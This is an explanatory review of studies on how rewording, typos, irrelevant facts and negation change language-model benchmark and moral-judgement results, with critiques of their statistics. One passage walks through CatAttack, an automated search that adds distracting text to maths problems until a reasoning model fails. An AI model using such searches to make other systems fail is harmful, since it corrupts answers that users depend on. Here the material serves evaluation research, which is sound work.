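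The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and safety questions on subjects such as self-preservation. They also worked on 500 SWE-bench tasks, which involve repairing real software. In addition, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that steps towards the minimum of a function.

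In all of these settings, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question and each SWE-bench task at the median length. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, except in Sonnet 4.

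Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though those results were noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts.

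Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which goes well beyond their data. In a blog post titled *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a ratio doesn't measure how large the errors are. The coding measure shows the problem. On a single check, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate *p*, so code that passes 99% of the time scores 0.99, far more "incoherent" than code that passes half the time. RobertM also points out that for the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with model size in four of five groups of questions. One of the researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across samples, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications.

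The finding about longer reasoning has held up better, though its cause is unsettled. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while longer arguments can support more of them. If so, the pattern comes from the questions rather than the models. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance there may be brittleness rather than instability. Whatever the cause, a noise floor measured on short questions is probably too low for long ones.

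### When noise swamps the effect

In 2026, participants in an AI safety training programme spent five days testing whether rephrasing prompts changes the results of alignment evaluations. They took seven prompts from evaluations of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 kinds of variation, from typos to changes of sentiment, and gave them to 14 models. Most effects differed from model to model and from test to test. The participants did not find that larger models were steadier or that deeper changes had larger effects, though they had expected both.

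The design gave them little chance of finding either pattern. They ran each original prompt 20 times but each variation only four times. The honesty and persuasion tests had two prompts each, so a model's score on a variation came from about eight answers. If the model behaves badly half the time, that score has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. They also had 1,092 combinations of variation, model and test, enough to produce about 55 false alarms at the 5% level. Many scores on the original prompts were already close to 0 or 1, so they had little room to move further in that direction.

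Presenting the sycophancy prompts as hypothetical consistently made models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that relationship. On the same test, nearly every model's score varied more between wordings than between reruns, so wording probably mattered, but there was too little data to show which wordings affected which models. The final run cost roughly $80, which would have been better spent on testing one or two kinds of variation with many more prompts.

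## Rewording the question and adding distractions

Researchers often test models by altering problems from GSM8K, a 2021 benchmark of about 8,500 school maths problems. One problem asks how many dozen eggs Claire uses in four weeks if she cooks a three-egg omelette every morning. She uses 3 × 28 = 84 eggs, or seven dozen. The table lists the main kinds of alteration, starting with those that change the question least.

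| Alteration | Example | Correct answer | What a wrong answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | "Claire coks a three-egg omlette evry morning" | 7 | The model depends on exact spelling |
| Paraphrase | "Claire's breakfast is always a three-egg omelette. How many dozen eggs is that over four weeks?" | 7 | It depends on familiar phrasing |
| New names and numbers | Omar uses four eggs a day for six weeks | 14 | It memorised the original, or its method only works some of the time |
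| Irrelevant fact | "Five of the eggs are smaller than average" | 7 | It uses every number in the question |
| Altered riddle | A farmer has to cross a river with a goat, in a boat that holds both. How many crossings? | 1 | It recites the solution to the riddle about the wolf, the goat and the cabbage |
| Missing premise | The problem leaves out the number of eggs in the omelette | It depends on the omelette | It invents the missing number |

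Typos, paraphrases and irrelevant facts don't change the correct answer. The tester usually has to work out a new answer for the other alterations.

### Typos, spacing and padding

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Brittlebench to measure the effect of small changes to a prompt and revised it in October 2026. Its word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and missing common words such as "of". Brittlebench also pads prompts with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. It can also add a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

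The researchers applied these changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models. Both commercial models date from the second half of 2025, so they were about a year old when the revision appeared. The table shows six of the eight models and lists the loss, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind.

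| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

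Claude's 6.5-point loss came from one word-level change, random runs of extra spaces. Claude lost an average of 3.2 points across all six word-level changes, and GPT-5 lost 5.5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and scored below Qwen3-32B even on unaltered questions, so its results understate what it can do.

The paper's headline fall of about 21% is the accuracy Llama 3.1 8B lost when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Its accuracy with the quotation marks was 21.9%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, and 10.7% when the prompt also contained worked examples. The marking software accepted an answer only inside a specified tag, so the model was probably failing to give its answer in the required form. That is a real defect but weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

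Word-level changes also cut Llama 3.3 70B's success rate on HumanEval's programming problems from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model copied the broken words from the prompt into its program, writing "i nt" for "int", so the program wouldn't run. On GSM8K, where the model didn't have to write code, the same changes lowered its score by only 3.2 points.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help much. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 points without it. Combining changes did more damage. Some pairs cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by about 45 points, and their order affected the result.

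Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the disruption, because even a swap between two nearly tied models counts as an altered ranking. The rank correlation with the original order (1 means the same order) was 0.91 with spaces around punctuation and 0.63 with line breaks around the prompt. The researchers did not rerun the unaltered questions, so it is unclear how often the ranking would have changed by chance.

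GPT-5 checked whether 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes could still be answered. It rejected only five, for example because a change had broken up the phrase "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile, because if GPT-5 rejected almost nothing, nearly all the disagreements must be over questions that the experts rejected. The share of spoiled questions could therefore be closer to 6% than to the reported 0.2%, which would explain part of the damage from typos.

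The typos themselves are heavy. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting one, which is worse than most people's typing.

### How Brittlebench scores brittleness

Brittlebench also gives each model a brittleness score, which is meant to separate hard questions from awkward wording. Let *pᵢ* be the share of wordings of question *i* that the model answers correctly, and record each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of all these results is then

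variance of *pᵢ* across questions + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

The first term is large when the model always solves some questions and never solves others. The second is large when the model's answer to the same question goes from right to wrong as the wording changes. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

Suppose three models each get 80% of answers right, so the total variance for each is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The first solves the same 80% of questions in every wording, so its score is 0. The second solves every question in 80% of the wordings, so its score is 1. The third always solves half of the questions and solves the other half in 60% of the wordings. Its variance between wordings of the same question averages half of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.12, so its score is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75.

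Differences between wordings accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models.

But the researchers ran each wording only once, so the score mixes brittleness with instability. A model unaffected by wording, but with an 80% chance of getting each question right, would score close to 1. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and call the wording term an upper bound. Their full formula has a third term for variation between identical runs, which they assume is negligible at nearly deterministic settings. That assumption is doubtful for commercial services, where answers can change even at temperature zero.

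Repeated runs would fix the problem. The variance from chance is half the noise floor. If the second term were 0.08 and the noise floor were 10%, chance would account for 0.05 of that term and the wording for only 0.03.

The score also depends on which changes the tester makes. Adding more typos would make every model look more brittle, so Brittlebench scores cannot be compared with scores from a different set of variants.

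### Rewordings that help

Some changes to the prompt raise accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 1.5 points when the prompt had extra spaces at each end, and Llama 3.1 70B gained about two points from paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions clearer by putting them in more standard language.

Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, report much bigger gains. They took 100 programming problems and had a small Llama model rewrite them as stories or games, move them to another subject, alter their examples, or add distracting constraints. According to the paper, altering the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 19% to 54.3%.

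That figure can't be the share of problems solved, because a percentage of 100 problems has to be a whole number. It may be the share of individual test cases that the code passed. The paper's breakdown by difficulty lists 15 of 33 easy problems, 14 of 50 medium ones and 2 of 17 hard ones, which makes the total 31% and the gain 12 points. For stories, the same model's gain is 3 points instead of the reported 25.7, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has a loss of 7 points instead of the reported gain of 3.2.

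A gain of 12 points is still substantial, and rewording might plausibly help. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 11 problems only when they carried "distracting" constraints, and Roh and colleagues suggest that these constraints spelled out assumptions the original left unstated. Some of the constraints were relevant, such as one stating that the input is a palindrome, which would make many problems easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded how well each rewrite kept the original logic, and its scores averaged 3.8 out of 10 for the distracting constraints and 8.9 for the stories.

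Other models did much worse on the rewrites. By the same breakdown, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 90 of the original problems but only 41 of the stories. When a rewrite moved a problem to another subject, the model sometimes restated the new task correctly and then wrote code for a simpler one.

### New names and numbers

A model that has seen a test question in training may recall the answer. Changing the numbers makes the recalled answer wrong, while the method stays the same.

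The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test. They gave these to 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Changing the names had a small effect on accuracy, and changing the numbers had a larger one. Adding steps to the problems also lowered accuracy. Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst, and the gap for Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points. The researchers suggested that models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data.

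Chance can explain much of that spread. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on a 100-question test has a standard deviation of 4 points. Among 50 such tests, the best score would typically beat the worst by about 18 points. The observed gaps are smaller, as expected if some questions are easier than others. A pupil who makes a careless slip in one problem in five would show the same spread, and most people would still say the pupil can reason.

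The fall in average accuracy is better evidence. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range on the new versions, which would be very unlikely by chance if each model were an independent test. But every model answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the typical new version, nearly all the models would show a fall. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose numbers close to the original ranges and checked that the models could do the arithmetic, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They suggest that the originals had leaked into training data. The fall was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

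A later test found a much larger effect from changing only how numbers are written. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, altered 677 GSM8K problems by swapping names or writing "5 dollars" for "$5" and "60 percent" for "60%". They counted the problems a model got right in the original but wrong in the variant.

| Model | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
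| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are surprisingly high for such a small change. If Mistral went from right to wrong on 63.1% of the problems, it can have solved at most 36.9% of the reformatted ones. Marking errors could be one explanation, since a model that reads "5 dollars" may answer "18 dollars" when the software expects "18". The count also leaves out answers that went from wrong to right, and the researchers ran each version only once, so we can't compare the rates with how often answers change when the same question is rerun. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024.

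Han and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models by copying the internal activations from a run on the original problem into the run on the variant, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 failures for Llama 3, 3 of 60 for Mistral and none for Qwen. The same outward failure can therefore have different internal causes, and a repair that works for one model may do nothing for another. The researchers' own repairs fixed at most 12% of any model's failures.

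### Alice's brother

A cleaner test of changing the numbers uses one short problem: "Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) call this the Alice in Wonderland problem in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They wrote four versions with different small numbers and gave each version to a model at least 30 times.

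The June 2023 release of GPT-4 answered each version of the question 60 times. It was almost always wrong on one version and always right on another. Chance cannot explain a gap that wide over 60 runs, so the model was brittle and not just unstable.

The problem requires the model to understand family relations and to add, and a failure at either could explain the wrong answers. The researchers therefore asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The question about the girls has the same answer as the original problem, *M* + 1. Models answered the easier questions reliably with every set of numbers, so they could do both steps but did not reliably combine them.

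Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did clearly better on average, but their scores still varied strongly between versions of the problem. Scores also go out of date because models can memorise published versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions that were public before its release than on newer ones, and Llama 3.1 8B went from zero to strong results after training on examples of the problem.

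The numbers in such a test need to be chosen carefully, because faulty reasoning can produce the right answer by luck. For example, if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters, so a model that mistakenly counts Alice's brothers will also answer three.

*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) makes the wider objection that most tests like these combine the change of wording with other demands, such as arithmetic, common sense, resolving ambiguity or ignoring distractions. When a model fails, it is hard to tell whether its basic method is brittle or one of the other skills is weak. The objection applies strongly to *GSM-Symbolic*. Nezhurina and colleagues partly answer it with easier questions that rule out weakness in some of the other skills.

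### Irrelevant facts

Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave each problem an extra clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, with the extra clause that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Across the models they tested in 2024, such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

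The models' mistake is partly understandable, because school problems rarely include a detail without a purpose, and a reader might reasonably suspect that the small kiwis aren't supposed to count. But the models still struggled when the researchers gave them several worked examples of the same question, or examples with similar irrelevant clauses.

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, ran a related test on thirteen models from 2024. When they added harmless details to GSM8K problems, such as that Claire is a fitness enthusiast, GPT-4o's score did not fall, but Llama 3.2 3B's fell by about 20%. They also appended long documents, such as Wikipedia pages and financial statements, until the prompt filled up to 90% of the model's context window. GPT-4o's number of correct answers fell by 62.5%, but o1-preview's fell by only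 3.6%. The long-document test probably measures how well a model keeps track of a question in a very long prompt more than how well it ignores a misleading fact.

Their numbers are rough because each experiment used only 56 problems, so one answer changes the score by 1.8 percentage points. The researchers also drew a new sample for each experiment instead of comparing results on the same problems. The model being tested wrote the harmless details itself, and some of them gave away part of the method. For example, one detail in Claire's problem was an instruction to consider her daily consumption and the total number of weeks.

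Neither this study nor Akimitsu's economics experiment repeats the 2024 test exactly, so they don't show how much the weakness has shrunk. The average loss in Akimitsu's experiment, which included models from as late as 2026, was 12.3 points. That is much smaller than the worst result from 2024 but shows that the weakness is still there. Researchers are still looking for its cause. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) examines which modules inside a model are responsible when an irrelevant clause leads it to the wrong answer.

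### Altered riddles and missing premises

A model has probably seen a famous riddle many times in training, and it can give the standard solution even when a small change has made that solution wrong. In a standard test of false belief, a bag contains popcorn but its label says chocolate, so a person who has only read the label should expect chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. The person could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. This failure shows more than a failure on a paraphrased question would, because the model has to notice the change and adjust its answer.

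Roh and colleagues tried the same idea with code by reversing the goal of each problem, for example from finding a maximum to finding a minimum. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 95% to 42.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 90% to 15%. Some models did fall back on the familiar solution, but these scores don't show how often, because many of the automatic tests still expected the answer to the original problem. Those tests failed code that solved the new problem and passed code that ignored the change. When a change to a problem alters the correct answer, the tester has to update the tests to match.

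If the problem doesn't give the size of Claire's omelette, the model should point this out or state an assumption. The tester has to decide beforehand whether a stated assumption counts as a pass. A model that answers seven without doing either may be recalling the original problem. A false premise, such as "since there are 30 days in four weeks", tests whether the model will correct the person asking.

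Missing information can also make a changed answer correct. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues had language models drive a car in a simulator. They hid or blurred information about the other cars, such as position, speed, acceleration and lane, and recorded how often the model's decision changed. But a driver who can't tell how fast the other cars are going should slow down. A tester should therefore count a changed decision as a failure only if it is worse given the information the model still has.

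### Automated search for damaging variants

Writing variants by hand is slow, and most variants don't cause errors. Automated search is faster. One model proposes variants, a cheap model filters them, and the tester tries the ones that pass on a stronger, more expensive model.

In CatAttack, an attack by Rajeev and colleagues, GPT-4o adds text to a maths problem, checks whether the problem still has the same meaning, and revises it if not. DeepSeek V3 then answers, and another model compares the answer with the known solution. If V3 is right, GPT-4o tries again, up to twenty times. The researchers used V3 as the filter because DeepSeek R1, their real target, writes long reasoning and is slow and expensive to run.

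The researchers began with 2,000 problems and dropped 382 that V3 got wrong in their original form, leaving 1,618 for the search. R1 failed on 114 altered problems, but only 60% of these had kept their original meaning. The researchers solved those by hand and found that R1 was wrong on about 80% of them. That leaves roughly 55 real errors, or 3.4% of the 1,618 problems.

Testing the successful variants on a second model saves money and also helps filter out those that worked only by luck, since they are no more likely than the original problems to make R1 fail. If V3 has a 2% chance of answering a problem wrongly on each attempt, whatever the added text, the chance of at least one wrong answer in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The search succeeded on 35% of problems, so luck alone could have produced a large share of its successes.

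Other methods guide the search more closely. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) starts from a multiple-choice question and generates one distracting variant for each wrong option. It then extends the variants that most reduce the tested model's success rate, penalizing long chains of changes. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) searches for new names for the objects and actions in planning problems, and finds some that make even strong LLM planners fail. Conventional planning software would give the same solution whatever the names are.

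Chakraborty and colleagues used a tree search to test their simulated driver. They allowed nine changes, such as hiding the other cars' speeds, adding noise, shuffling the details, or telling the model to drive aggressively. These combine into 240 possible settings. The search makes one change at a time, samples five decisions from the model at each new setting, and favours changes that make the decisions more varied or more dangerous. Variation among the five decisions indicates instability, and including danger as a criterion means the search can also find settings where the model makes the same bad decision every time.

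Trying all 240 settings in twenty traffic situations takes 24,000 calls to the model and can cost over $100, so the researchers also ran searches that visited only about 60 settings per situation. About 45% of the visited settings produced more than two different actions in five tries, which was also the share when they searched all the settings. On this measure, the partial search found unstable settings no faster than picking 60 at random would have, although the researchers conclude that it is efficient.

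The smaller searches did preserve the differences between models. With either method, about 60% of settings were unstable for Llama 3.2 3B and roughly 20% to 25% for Qwen3 8B. A tester who only wants to compare models could therefore use a quarter of the compute.

### The worst case is not the average

An adversarial search tries many versions of a question and keeps only those that make the model fail. Its success rate therefore doesn't measure the error rate for ordinary users, who don't keep rewording a question until the model gets it wrong.

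CatAttack's headline result compares a worst case with an average. Rajeev and colleagues report a 4.5% error rate for R1, counting a problem as a failure if any of the three added sentences led to a wrong answer. They compare this with a 1.5% error rate for one ordinary run. If R1's errors were independent across runs, at least one of three ordinary runs would be wrong on 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%, of problems, even without the added sentences.

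The real chance figure is probably lower, because errors tend to occur on the same hard problems. Two of the three sentences also raised the error rate on their own. But the average error rate across the three sentences was about 2.4%, and that is the figure to compare with 1.5%.

The worst-case error rate also rises with the number of rewordings tried. If each harmless rewording has an independent 1% chance of producing a wrong answer, trying 20 rewordings will produce at least one error on about 18% of questions, and trying 100 will do so on about 63%. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the tester reports how many rewordings they tried.

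Worst cases still matter when somebody can choose the wording on purpose, or when a single error would have serious consequences. Romanou and colleagues cite Bowen Cao and colleagues' argument that the worst score across equivalent prompts is more informative than the average, because it sets a lower bound on what the model can do. That is a good reason to report the worst score, but a search finds only the worst wording it tried, and a more determined attacker might find a worse one.

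To estimate the average effect, testers should draw variants at random from wording that users really produce, and count the harmless ones too. They should retest any damaging variant found by searching, using new questions and repeated runs of both the original and altered versions, because part of its apparent effect was luck. For example, the sentence about cats had no measurable effect on R1 when Rajeev and colleagues retested it this way.

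## Asking the opposite question

An inverted variant asks the opposite question, so a coherent model must reverse its answer. Such variants suit moral questions, which rarely have an agreed answer. People disagree about whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery, but it is incoherent to say both that he should and that he shouldn't.

### Converting the answers

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses the robbery as one of fourteen dilemmas. The model reads the story and a proposal, and replies "agree" or "disagree". The tester collects thirty replies to "They should rob the store" and thirty to "They should not rob the store".

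The raw replies can't be compared directly, because agreeing with one proposal means the opposite of agreeing with the other. The tester therefore converts each reply to 1 if it endorses the robbery and 0 if it does not. Agreeing with "should" and disagreeing with "should not" both count as 1. If *d* is 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree", and *n* is 1 for a negated proposal and 0 otherwise, the converted answer is |*d* − *n*|. Elkins and Chun call this logical polarity normalisation.

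They also use two longer phrasings that mention the goal. The Syntactic Variation Index (SVI) is the gap between the phrasings with the highest and lowest endorsement rates:

SVI = max *P*(*f*) − min *P*(*f*),

where *P*(*f*) is the share of runs that endorse the act under phrasing *f*. In this invented example, a model answers each phrasing thirty times:

| Proposal | Agree | Disagree | Endorses robbery |
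|---|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store | 27 | 3 | 27/30 = 0.90 |
| They should not rob the store | 18 | 12 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
| They should save their daughter even if they must rob the store | 24 | 6 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| They should not save their daughter if they must rob the store | 15 | 15 | 15/30 = 0.50 |

The SVI is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The top two rows show incoherence because the model agreed in 45 of 60 runs. A model with one settled view would agree with at most one of the two proposals, and so in at most 30 runs.

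A model that always endorses the robbery and one that never does both score 0, so the index doesn't measure which side of the dilemma a model favors. It depends only on the highest and lowest rates, so rates of 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.90 would give the same 0.50.

### How much of the score is chance

Elkins and Chun call a score below 0.2 robust, a score from 0.2 up to 0.5 moderately fragile, and anything higher highly fragile. Chance alone can bring a model's score close to 0.2.

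Suppose a model endorses the robbery with probability 0.5 however the tester phrases the proposal. Its true SVI is zero, but each observed rate comes from thirty runs and so has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 0.091. The highest of four such rates exceeds the lowest by about 2.06 standard deviations on average, so the expected SVI is 0.19. This model would fail to qualify as robust almost half the time.

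Chance adds less to the score when the model is nearly certain, about 0.08 at a true rate of 0.95. It adds more with more phrasings, as it does for any worst-case score, and ten phrasings at a true rate of 0.5 would give about 0.28. Running each of the four phrasings 300 times instead of thirty lowers the expected score at that rate to 0.06.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) simulates this chance component and subtracts it. The component is 0.02 to 0.05 for fifteen of the sixteen models, because they mostly gave the same answer in every run. Subtracting it lowers the score of the sixteenth, Gemini 3 Flash, from 0.18 to 0.07.

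### The two audits

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* covers 23 models and reports 39,975 valid decisions. That total must include answers from three models that the researchers excluded, since 23 models could have given at most 38,640. The average SVI was 0.52. Only 13% of the model-dilemma combinations counted as robust, and 45% were highly fragile.

| Endorsement rate by phrasing | Small open models | US commercial | Chinese commercial |
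|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Should not do it | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| **Average SVI** | **0.81** | **0.36** | **0.36** |

The three groups gave similar answers when the proposal used "should" but different answers when it contained "not". Elkins and Chun attribute the gap between small open models and commercial ones to investment in alignment, but they did not measure that investment. Size is another obvious explanation, since all eight open models had seven billion parameters or fewer. Openness is probably not the cause, since several of the "commercial" Chinese models, including DeepSeek V3.2, also have downloadable weights. Not all commercial models had low scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, the same as two of the small open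 models.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* covers sixteen models and about 27,000 decisions. It renames the SVI the Negation Sensitivity Index but keeps the same formula. The small open models again generally had the highest scores. Elkins and Chun also found that pairs of models agreed on 73% of answers to "should" but only 59% of answers to "should not", without correcting for chance agreement.

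The two audits share all fourteen dilemmas and fifteen of their models, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Most of the shared models scored similarly in both, but Gemini 3 Flash scored a perfect 0.00 in the 23-model audit and 0.18 in the other.

In the sixteen-model audit, financial, business and military dilemmas produced much larger swings than medical ones, with average scores of 0.63 to 0.65 against 0.36. Each field had two dilemmas, so the difference could easily reflect the particular stories rather than the fields.

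### Neither required nor forbidden

In another dilemma, a parent in poverty can take a well-paid job at a weapons manufacturer or badly paid work that fits their pacifist values. Many people would say the parent is free to choose, and would therefore disagree with both "They should take the weapons job" and "They should not take the weapons job". These replies are sincere and consistent, but the conversion turns them into 0 and 1, which gives an SVI of 1.00, the worst possible score.

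Rejecting "They should not take the job" only permits taking the job and doesn't endorse it. Logicians call "should" and "should not" contraries, meaning that they can both be false but can't both be true. The exact opposite of "They should not take the job" is "They may take the job". A tester can avoid mistaking two rejections for a contradiction by asking whether the act is permissible, or by offering "either is acceptable" as a third reply.

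Elkins and Chun acknowledge this and treat the index as an upper bound on instability. They argue that the loophole made no difference in practice, because only one of 198 hand-coded responses described the act as permissible but not required. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models had to choose either "agree" or "disagree" before writing their reasons. A model that had just picked one side would be unlikely to explain that both were fine.

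Adding the raw agreement rates for "should" and "should not" helps to identify contradictions. If the total is above 1, the model must sometimes agree with both, which is a contradiction. If it is below 1, the model sometimes rejects both, which may be coherent because an act can be permitted without being required. The total was 0.46 for the small open models, 0.92 for the US models and 1.16 for the Chinese ones. The small models were by far the furthest from 1, but in the direction that may be coherent.

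The small models probably didn't have a subtle view of moral permission, though. A model that replied "disagree" to everything without reading it would have endorsement rates of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and an SVI of 1.00. OLMo 3 7B, the most fragile model in the 23-model audit, scored exactly that.

### What people found in the responses

Two trained annotators read the 198 responses from the sixteen-model audit and recorded whether each one supported the act, opposed it, called it permissible, was uncertain, or refused to judge. The conversion rule had counted 102 of the responses as endorsements, but the annotators judged that 39 of these (38%) were not. In 25 of the 39, the written reasoning opposed the act.

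The agree/disagree format over-counts endorsement by 38% in this sense, or by 62% when measured against the 63 real endorsements. None of the nine apparent endorsements under "should" was wrong, but 26 of the 57 under the negated goal were.

Averaged over the sixteen models, the converted endorsement rate was roughly 28% for "should", 42% for "should not" and 65% for the negated goal. With human coding, adjusted for how the researchers drew the sample, the rates were 34%, 26% and 42%. In these corrected figures, endorsement fell slightly from "should" to "should not" instead of rising. Under the negated phrasings, it was between 32% and 36% for all three groups of models, so most of the gap between small and commercial models disappeared.

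The coding supports some instability, but much less than the headline figures indicate, although Elkins and Chun say it confirms that the instability is genuine. The small models' decisions still clearly conflict with their reasons often. This happened in 32% of their responses, compared with 4.5% for US models and 3% for Chinese ones.

The prompt may explain much of this. It contains the story, the proposal and a form with a field for "agree" or "disagree", but no question and no indication of what the model is supposed to agree with. A model could easily write "disagree" to mean it disapproves of the robbery. If their answers are read literally, the US commercial models rejected "should not rob" in 98% of runs, yet in every run they agreed that the man should not save his daughter if it means robbing the store. Confusion about what "disagree" refers to seems more likely than a nearly unanimous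 change of mind about theft.

The negated-goal phrasing is also ambiguous. Someone who disagrees with "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store" may be objecting to not saving a child, without approving of the robbery. The index takes the highest rate among the four phrasings, and this phrasing had the highest average in all three groups. A tester who wants to measure the effect of "not" should therefore compute the index from the two short proposals alone.

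### A lean towards "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave moral dilemmas to four chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to 285 people in the United States. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the chatbots tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant the same thing. Rewording a question could therefore reverse a chatbot's advice. The human participants did not show this pattern.

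Training for chat may cause the bias. Llama 3.1 had it after chat training but not before. Maier told Dolan that attempts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had caused the bias.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with survey statements. The models instead leaned towards "no", whether that answer expressed agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing the neutral option labels A and B with "yes" and "no" increased negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

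*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The paper concludes that earlier claims about models' moral preferences are untenable because the way researchers presented the options confounded the results.

### Separating the verdict from the word

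Suppose a model answers "no" to "Do you approve of the robbery? Answer only with yes or no." It may disapprove of the robbery, or it may favor the word "no" or whichever option comes last. If it also answers "no" to "Do you oppose the robbery?", that would suggest that something other than a moral view affects its answers, but it wouldn't show what.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varies these things separately. The study covers ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. The models answered questions about twenty dilemmas in 1,353,104 calls, most of them in July and August 2026. The main analysis uses eighteen of the dilemmas, because some models refused to discuss the other two, which are about a vet. The large number of calls makes the result for each dilemma precise, but eighteen dilemmas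 are a small sample of moral questions.

Let *a* be the rate at which a model endorses an act when the question says "approve", and *o* the rate when it says "oppose". Endorsing means saying "yes" to "approve" and "no" to "oppose". Two quantities then separate the model's view from its bias:

stance = *a* + *o* − 1, and flip = *a* − *o*.

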